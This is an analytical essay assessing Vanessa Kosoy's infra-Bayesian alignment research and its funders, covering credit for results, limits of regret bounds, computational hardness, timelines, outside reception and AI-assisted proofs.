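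Weinstein is the only mathematician whose salary ALTER is known to have paid from one of its own research grants, and ALTER reported no theorem or paper from that appointment. Some of the Lightspeed grant may have paid for later results, but ALTER has not published how it divided the money. ALTER therefore gets no credit for results if credit requires proof that its own grants paid for them.

That test is too strict, since ALTER also helped to keep researchers employed. ALTER's best claim to credit is for Appel's work. MIRI was turning away from mathematical work when ALTER-US hired Appel in the first half of 2024, and a year later Appel and Kosoy published the most general regret bounds the agenda has produced. Appel might have found another grant, but one of the agenda's two long-standing funders was leaving. ALTER-US might also have started without ALTER's help, since its legal home was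 Ashgro, not ALTER, and in that case ALTER deserves less credit.

Similarly, Szucs had already written about quantum logic for a MATS research sprint before ALTER-US hired him. But the salary probably made it much easier to turn that project into a long and difficult calculation.

The bandit work would most likely have happened anyway. It began as Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, which she completed in May 2024 under Shai Shalev-Shwartz at the Hebrew University. In the journal version she thanks him for emphasising the need for examples, so the examples of the traffic lights and the patient with three symptoms may be partly due to him. The work on string machines and haggling came out of MATS, which would have run Kosoy's stream whether or not ALTER existed.

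ALTER's contribution to the work on ambiguous learning is less clear. ALTER employed Kosoy when she wrote the paper, but the subject also suited a doctoral student of Shay Moran. Moran pointed her to apple tasting and suggested a way to reduce infinite hypothesis classes to finite ones, and he co-authored four of the 14 works cited in the 2025 version. She might well have written something similar on a student's income.

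By October 2026, ALTER mainly paid Kosoy and handled some administration. Kosoy and Pathak describe a few months of work with AI models released in 2026 and thank ARIA. ARIA therefore seems to have supported the research after October 2025, although ALTER had been unsure of its contract beyond that date. This fits ALTER's report that CORAL had new money from "AISI / ARIA".

Other researchers might eventually have found some of these results. In a later review of her thesis announcement, *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits*, Kosoy notes that Tian and colleagues had already proved what was technically a robust regret bound, though they were studying zero-sum games and did not present it that way. Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David have a framework similar to Kosoy's for hypotheses that allow several labels. The broader programme, which tries to combine such results into a theory of aligned agents, has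 no obvious substitute.

### The distance from deep learning

The most obvious objection is that Kosoy's theorems are not about the AI systems people are building. Petillo asked her why she did not focus on the most widely used methods. She replied that her programme is based on the idea that learning is the central part of thinking, which she thinks recent technology supports well. Deep learning is one way to learn, but nobody has a good mathematical account of why it works. Researchers have results for networks with two or three layers, or under other simplifying assumptions, but they cannot describe the class of hypotheses that large networks learn. She hopes someone will solve this problem and that she can then add the solution to her theory.

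Kosoy gave two further reasons for working at a more general level. First, today's algorithms might not be the ones that lead to human-level AI. Second, a theory of alignment has to cover people as well as machines, because an AI that learns human values needs some account of what it means for a human to have values.

The first reason has weakened since she gave it in 2023. AI systems based on deep learning now prove major open theorems, and one improved the main result of her latest paper. The second reason does not depend on which algorithm becomes dominant. But it is a reason to work on value learning and the definition of an agent, whereas the papers from 2025 and 2026 are about regret and prediction errors.

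Kosoy also doubts that imitating people will be enough. In her view, a system strong enough to defend against dangerous AI would have to make plans far beyond anything in its human-written training data, and nobody knows whether it would still behave well when it did. This is a reason to want guarantees, but it does not show that her theory will provide them for real systems. The bounds in all four regret and prediction papers apply to algorithms designed for the purpose, and none of the papers proves anything about neural networks. To get guarantees in practice, someone would have to show that an existing AI system's training produces low regret in Kosoy's sense, or replace the system with a competitive one whose training does.

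### What a bound on total regret leaves out

UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of research questions from the institute's Alignment Project, raises a different problem in its section on overseeing capable AI systems. A regret bound for continued training covers only average performance, so single errors can still happen, and in high-stakes work even one may be too many. One of the document's examples of a catastrophic mistake is recommending 100 times the correct dose of a drug.

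The same limitation applies to Kosoy's bounds. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a theorem limits regret to 1,000 over a million rounds. An agent that loses 0.001 in every round satisfies this bound, but so does one that fails completely in 1,000 rounds and performs perfectly in the rest. The difference may not matter much if the agent controls traffic lights, but a complete failure could be fatal if it is treating a patient.

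Kosoy's work on traps is an attempt to deal with irreversible damage, but none of her published regret bounds covers them.

### Algorithms that take too long

At first, Kosoy was not very worried that her regret bounds came without efficient algorithms. In her review of *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits*, she wrote that the linear problem probably lacked an efficient algorithm "just because nobody got around to solving it".

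The 2026 paper shows that she was half right. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for one version of the problem, but their hardness results make it unlikely that more attention will produce one that always works for the natural case of a finite list of outcomes. Designers can still look for hypothesis classes with helpful structure.

Kosoy and Pathak also argue that the usual alternative, *agnostic* learning, is no easier. An agnostic learner assumes nothing about the environment and tries to match the best strategy in a given class. They point out that many natural prediction problems become computationally intractable in this form, even when they are easy with a true hypothesis. Agnostic reinforcement learning also usually needs an impractical amount of data. The comparison is fair and makes robust learning reasonable to try, but it does not make it likely that robust learning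 will scale to a system as complex as a modern AI model.

Kosoy considers the linear results a useful test on a toy model, because they show that infra-Bayesian agents do not need an impossible amount of data. She writes that it is still an open question whether any descendant of these algorithms will belong to the final theory.

### Slow progress and little time

MIRI's leaders gave up on this kind of theory because they thought too little time remained, but Kosoy expected to have decades. In 2023 she told Petillo that forecasts of human-level AI within ten years were "a little extreme". She also gave an argument that doesn't depend on a particular forecast: a solution in five years is better than one in ten, which is better than one in 20.

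This argument supports starting the research early much better than it supports expecting to finish it. Two and a half years after Kosoy completed her thesis in May 2024, the robust theory covers many more kinds of decision and has an efficient algorithm for one special case. It does not yet cover traps, and the proposal for an aligned AI, physicalist superimitation, is still informal. Unless progress speeds up greatly, the programme will need the decades Kosoy expected in 2023.

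A funder who expects dangerous AI within a few years could still support the work with a small grant, in case dangerous AI is delayed or AI systems speed up the mathematics. A funder who thinks neither is likely has good reason to spend the money elsewhere.

### Readers and users outside the group

The reader who asked Kosoy what the ambiguous learning paper had to do with alignment wanted more people to try approaches like hers, and thought that few did partly because she did not explain why the work was necessary. She had already linked to the relevant part of her account of the agenda, but a newcomer would have had to read a lot to see the connection.

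The papers do little to help with this. The introductions to the three papers from 2024 and 2025 motivate the mathematics with examples such as emojis, household robots and share portfolios, and do not mention alignment. This probably makes them more accessible to learning theorists. Kosoy and Pathak, by contrast, open with the danger of a superintelligence whose goals differ from people's, and call their work a small step towards solving the alignment problem.

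Specialists outside the group have accepted the work as mathematics. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the bandit article, and COLT accepted papers in both 2025 and 2026. Reviewers for these venues judge whether a result is correct, new and interesting to their field, but they do not have to decide whether it makes AI safer. Acceptance is therefore good evidence against the suspicion that the agenda is bad mathematics, but weak evidence that it will help with alignment.

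The clearest sign of interest from an outside institution is again on UK AISI's list. In one question, the institute asks for guarantees about agents that can run on the hardware of leading AI companies, instead of "theoretical proxies" such as Solomonoff inductors. Solomonoff inductors are idealised predictors that consider every possible program, as AIXI does. The institute wants a language for hypotheses that gives simpler ones more weight and lets a computer work out the best plan and the expected regret in time polynomial in the length of the description. It suggests two of Kosoy's ideas as candidates, string machines and compositional polytope MDPs, which are a way of building decision problems from parts.

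This is a serious compliment, because the institute lists the question as one on which it knows of no earlier work. It is also a demanding test, because the existing theorems about string machines cover running time but not planning or learning.

In another question on the list, the institute asks for a theory of agents with an "internal compute channel" that learn which program governs it. This is close to Kosoy's metacognitive agents, although the institute does not cite her there. Most of the list is about how gradient descent shapes neural networks, when good behaviour carries over to new situations, and how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. The institute's interest in learning theory therefore extends well beyond Kosoy's version. Still, the citation makes it somewhat more plausible that CORAL's money from AISI came from the Alignment Project.

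ARIA's support is stronger evidence of interest, since it paid for the research. In July 2026 its former programme director, David Dalrymple, also published an introduction to imprecise beliefs, which Kosoy and Pathak cite for cases where a single probability is not enough. But a funder can value imprecise probability without accepting the rest of Kosoy's programme, since the idea is much older than infra-Bayesianism. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described cases where one probability is not enough, and in 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the maximin rule for sets of probabilities from axioms about preferences.

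### Whether mathematicians are still the scarce resource

ALTER's hiring, its prize and much of the training around the agenda rested on the belief that the agenda had more good problems than people able to solve them. The evidence for this was never complete. A lack of money stopped the 2025 mentoring programme, and Kosoy's time limited how many newcomers she could guide. AI has now also changed the supply of mathematical skill.

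Kosoy and Pathak give an unusually detailed account of how they used AI. Before GPT-6 Astra improved their regret bound, they had brainstormed many times with GPT-5.6 and later GPT-6. The models had also helped them find relevant literature for the results they proved mostly by themselves.

AI also helped Kosoy and Pathak write the paper. They wrote most of the main text themselves, but models drafted the proofs in the appendices from notes and detailed guidelines. They revised the drafts and the guidelines over several rounds.

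A programme might once have given a newly hired mathematician the task of improving a bound like this. If a model can do it from a good set of notes, the agenda needs fewer people whose main strength is proving theorems that others have stated. Such a model may also make a small team more productive, which would help a group that has had trouble growing.

CORAL still seems to need mathematicians. The model started with a precisely defined problem, a weaker theorem and months of notes, all prepared by people who understood the theory. Someone also has to check long proofs and notice when a correct theorem answers the wrong question. Kosoy's time may limit the research even more if models produce results faster than she and a few colleagues can judge them.

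The best recruits may now be people who can choose good definitions, a skill that ALTER also tried to reward with its prize. Several of the agenda's main problems still need such definitions. In the problem of traps, for example, researchers have to decide what successful learning should mean before they or an AI model can prove that an agent achieves it.
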